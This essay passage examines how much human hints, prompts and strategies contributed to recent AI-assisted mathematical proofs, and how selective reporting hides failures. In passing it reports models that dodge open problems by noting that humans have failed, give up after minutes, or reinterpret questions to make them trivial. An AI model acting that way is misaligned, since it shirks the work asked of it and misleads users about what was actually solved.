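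In another case in the collection, extra thinking time did more than outside help. It concerns gradient descent, a method that finds the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. A recent paper examined how long the steps can be if each improvement must be no larger than the one before. Its first version proved that steps up to 1/L are always short enough, where L measures how quickly the slope can change, and that steps longer than 1.75/L can fail. Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro this version and asked for a better result. It proved in under 18 minutes that steps up to 1.5/L work, which closed two thirds of the gap.

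The human researchers had closed the whole gap in the second version of their paper. OpenAI's internal models, which could think for a few hours, also proved the full result from the question alone. These were different models, so it is unclear how GPT-5 Pro would have done without the paper. The paper may even have hindered GPT-5 Pro, since the model's proof was a variation on the one in the first version, whereas the optimal result needed a cleverer combination of inequalities.

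### Telling a model to keep going

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about 50 years. The conjecture is about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines called edges. A cycle is a loop that doesn't repeat an edge or pass through a point twice. The conjecture says that every graph has a collection of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice, unless the graph has a bridge, an edge whose removal would disconnect some of its points. For example, in the graph formed by the corners and edges of a cube, each edge borders two of the six faces, so the cycles around the faces use every edge twice.

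OpenAI's *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”* contains the full instructions and no idea for the proof, though it lists very general directions, such as algebra, induction and embeddings. OpenAI told the model to assume that a proof exists, run up to 64 agents at once, and keep most of them unaware of the currently favoured approach. The model also had to spend at least eight hours before giving up, and could not reply that the problem was open. The run took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

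The closest thing to mathematical help in the prompt was a list of mistakes to look for, such as mistaking a closed route that repeats an edge for a cycle, or relying on an unproved statement that is as hard as the conjecture. Such a list helps with checking a proof, and someone can write it without knowing a solution. The instruction to assume a proof exists was also useful, because it directed the agents away from looking for a counterexample. If they would otherwise have divided their effort equally between proving and disproving the conjecture, the instruction gave them about one bit of information. But OpenAI had no proof when it wrote the prompt, so the instruction was a guess that turned out to be right.

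Howlett (2026) reports in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that, according to the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, most of the prompt was there to make the model put in enough effort. Many mathematicians have found that models try to avoid open problems by pointing out that people have failed to solve them. A model that gives up after a few minutes may seem to lack an idea when it has only stopped searching. Encouragement can then help it solve the problem without telling it anything about the solution. Howlett adds that the proof mostly combined methods people had already tried, which fits this explanation. OpenAI's document doesn't include results for a plainer prompt.

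Claude received even less guidance in an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026. The person running it mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself", which Anthropic thinks helped Claude overcome its initial doubts. Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 other agents vet its approaches, according to Scientific American. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it found a new related result.

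When OpenAI tried a model on First Proof, a set of research-level problems, it limited human supervision but sometimes suggested that the model retry certain strategies. Such a suggestion is a small hint even if the model came up with the strategy, because a person has chosen which idea deserves more work.

### A strategy for the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis limits how much the number of primes up to a given number can differ from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean and Mathlib communities have verified the proof.

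Here the human supplied mathematical direction as well as encouragement. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge describes working to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guiding Claude to a comparable situation for the real problem. Claude then increasingly took the lead and far outpaced Alpöge near the end.

The proof derives from an argument by the mathematician Stepanov, who worked with function fields, number systems in which a version of the hypothesis is easier to prove. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function equals zero at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Ideas from the simpler setting led Alpöge and Claude to consider chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link in the chain imitates some of the missing multiplicity. For a sum over the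 whole numbers up to X, Claude then proposed a chain of √X links, or a thousand links for a sum up to a million. Alpöge says this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians the most.

Alpöge's strategy resembles the opening of an outline. It specified what kind of argument Claude should look for and where, but Claude supplied some of the main steps. The strategy also wasn't ready in advance. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with a related result that OpenAI had just announced, so work by another company's models also contributed.

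The August attempt is the closest thing to a comparison without the strategy, and it failed to prove the hypothesis. That is consistent with Alpöge's guidance having been necessary. But by November Claude could build on newly published results, and it may also have had more time or been a stronger version.

The public record doesn't show how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge published four pages of explanation and a 17-million-line Lean archive. The prompts and the conversations with Claude are not public. Readers can use the archive to verify that the proof is correct, but not to tell who thought of each step.

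### A proof that came before the human strategy

For the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, by contrast, the model found a proof first, and a mathematician then turned it into a general method. The conjecture concerns number systems in which factorisation into primes is not unique. If √−5 counts as a number, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Each such system has a class group, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails.

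Google DeepMind's agents proved one case in a paper released on 2 December 2026. It covers imaginary quadratic fields, the systems built from the square root of a negative number. In their class groups, the number of elements x for which 5x = 0 averages exactly 2. (Here 5x means x combined with itself five times, and the count includes the zero element.)

The agents' key step was to treat y = 2x as a second unknown. The equations 2x = y and 2y = −x together give 4x = −x, so 5x = 0. The first two equations can be written as x + x − y = 0 and y + y + x = 0, so each combines only three elements. The condition 3x = 0 has the same form, and mathematicians found its average in 1971. The new problem was still much harder because its solutions no longer lie in a regular, easily counted arrangement.

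An outline for this proof could have begun with those two equations, but no human supplied them. 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) recounts the paper's description of what happened. Cogentic, a multi-agent system running on an internal version of Gemini 4, first showed that the average grows at most very slowly, and then that it stays below a fixed limit. The research team pushed it to find the exact value. It proved that the average is greater than 1, and finally that it is exactly 2. The mathematician Carlo Pagano, the only outside collaborator, understood enough of the argument to extract its central idea only after this.

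Pagano generalised the idea to every odd prime and gave the general method back to the agents. (For 7, the equations y = 2x, z = 2y and x = 2z would give x = 8x, so 7x = 0.) They used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem, a result about how much the number of solutions to 3x = 0 varies, and a better upper limit for 7. In this second stage, the agents had something like a human outline, though Pagano had derived it from their own proof. Nobody has reported whether they could have found the later results without it.

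Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the system made both the initial discovery and the later advances under Pagano's guidance. The company's account does not specify what Pagano said before the first proof. On 3 December the public repository contained only the two papers and documentation, with no prompts or logs.

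### Missing comparisons and missing failures

Few of these cases come with a run that shows what the model could do without the human's help.

| Case | Main human help | Without that help |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad Problems 1 and 2 | The name of a general method | The same model succeeded, using more computation |
| Black-hole symmetries | An easier equation to solve first | One failed attempt |
| Gradient descent | A paper with a weaker result | Different models succeeded, with more time |
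| Cycle double cover conjecture | Instructions for searching and checking | No published run |
| Riemann hypothesis | A strategy from a simpler setting | An earlier attempt failed |
| Cohen–Lenstra, first proof | The problem and a push for the exact value | No published run |
| Cohen–Lenstra, later results | A general method | No published run |

The olympiad case has the cleanest comparison, and the hints were unnecessary there. In the black-hole case, the model failed without help and then succeeded with it, but it made only one attempt each way.

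A worthless hint can seem to work when people add it only after a failure, and selective reporting makes this worse. Suppose a thousand researchers each ask a model a question that it answers correctly 5% of the time, and the 950 or so who get a wrong answer try again with a worthless hint. About 48 of them will get a correct answer. If only these 48 report their results, readers won't see any of the cases where the hint failed.

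Companies also report successes more readily than failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, each found for under $2,000. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them. Without that number, nobody can work out how often the model succeeds on its own, let alone how much a hint would help.

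One of the few counts that include failures comes from Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia in early 2026. Of 200 answers that experts could clearly grade, 137 were fundamentally wrong, according to The Decoder. Another 50 were correct only because the model had reinterpreted the question to make it trivial, and 13 answered the question as intended. These figures are out of date as a measure of ability, but they show how many failures a short list of successes can leave out.

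Most of the people describing these cases work with or for the company that developed the model. They are often the only ones who know what happened, but they have an interest in how independent the model appears. Complete logs and new attempts without the human suggestions would help show how independent it was.

### Results without a human outline

The cases are better evidence for the narrower claim that models can now solve some major research problems without a human outline. One documented success is enough to establish this, even if other attempts failed. The cycle double cover conjecture is the clearest example, because the whole prompt is public and contains no plan for the proof. The first Cohen–Lenstra proof appears to be another, since the central idea came from the agents, according to the published account.

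Some recent results involved even less human input. On 25 November 2026, Google published six papers by Cogentic, including one with a faster proven method for factoring whole numbers. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* that humans supplied only the initial prompt. In February, Google DeepMind (2026) had described a paper in arithmetic geometry that an AI produced without human intervention.

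The share of problems that models solve using a human's strategy is unknown. Pagel counts about three famous mathematical problems solved per year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. But the 13 include the Riemann hypothesis, for which Alpöge supplied a strategy, so the count doesn't measure how often AI worked alone.

People still chose most of the problems, and sometimes decided that a partial result wasn't good enough. Choosing well can be a real contribution, because current models are better suited to problems that need only a new combination of known methods than to problems that need a new theory. Howlett suggests that companies have been finding problems that need only known methods among those reputed to be hard.

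Models now also supply outlines to mathematicians. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of primes, do not exist. Mathematicians have since competed to simplify it, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports. Ben Green of the University of Oxford found an elegant version in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model and claims no human originality for it. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who assembled another version, generally doesn't read AI-written papers directly. Kerr asks a model for the main ideas of a proof, then tries to fill in the details without the model's help, returning with more questions when stuck.
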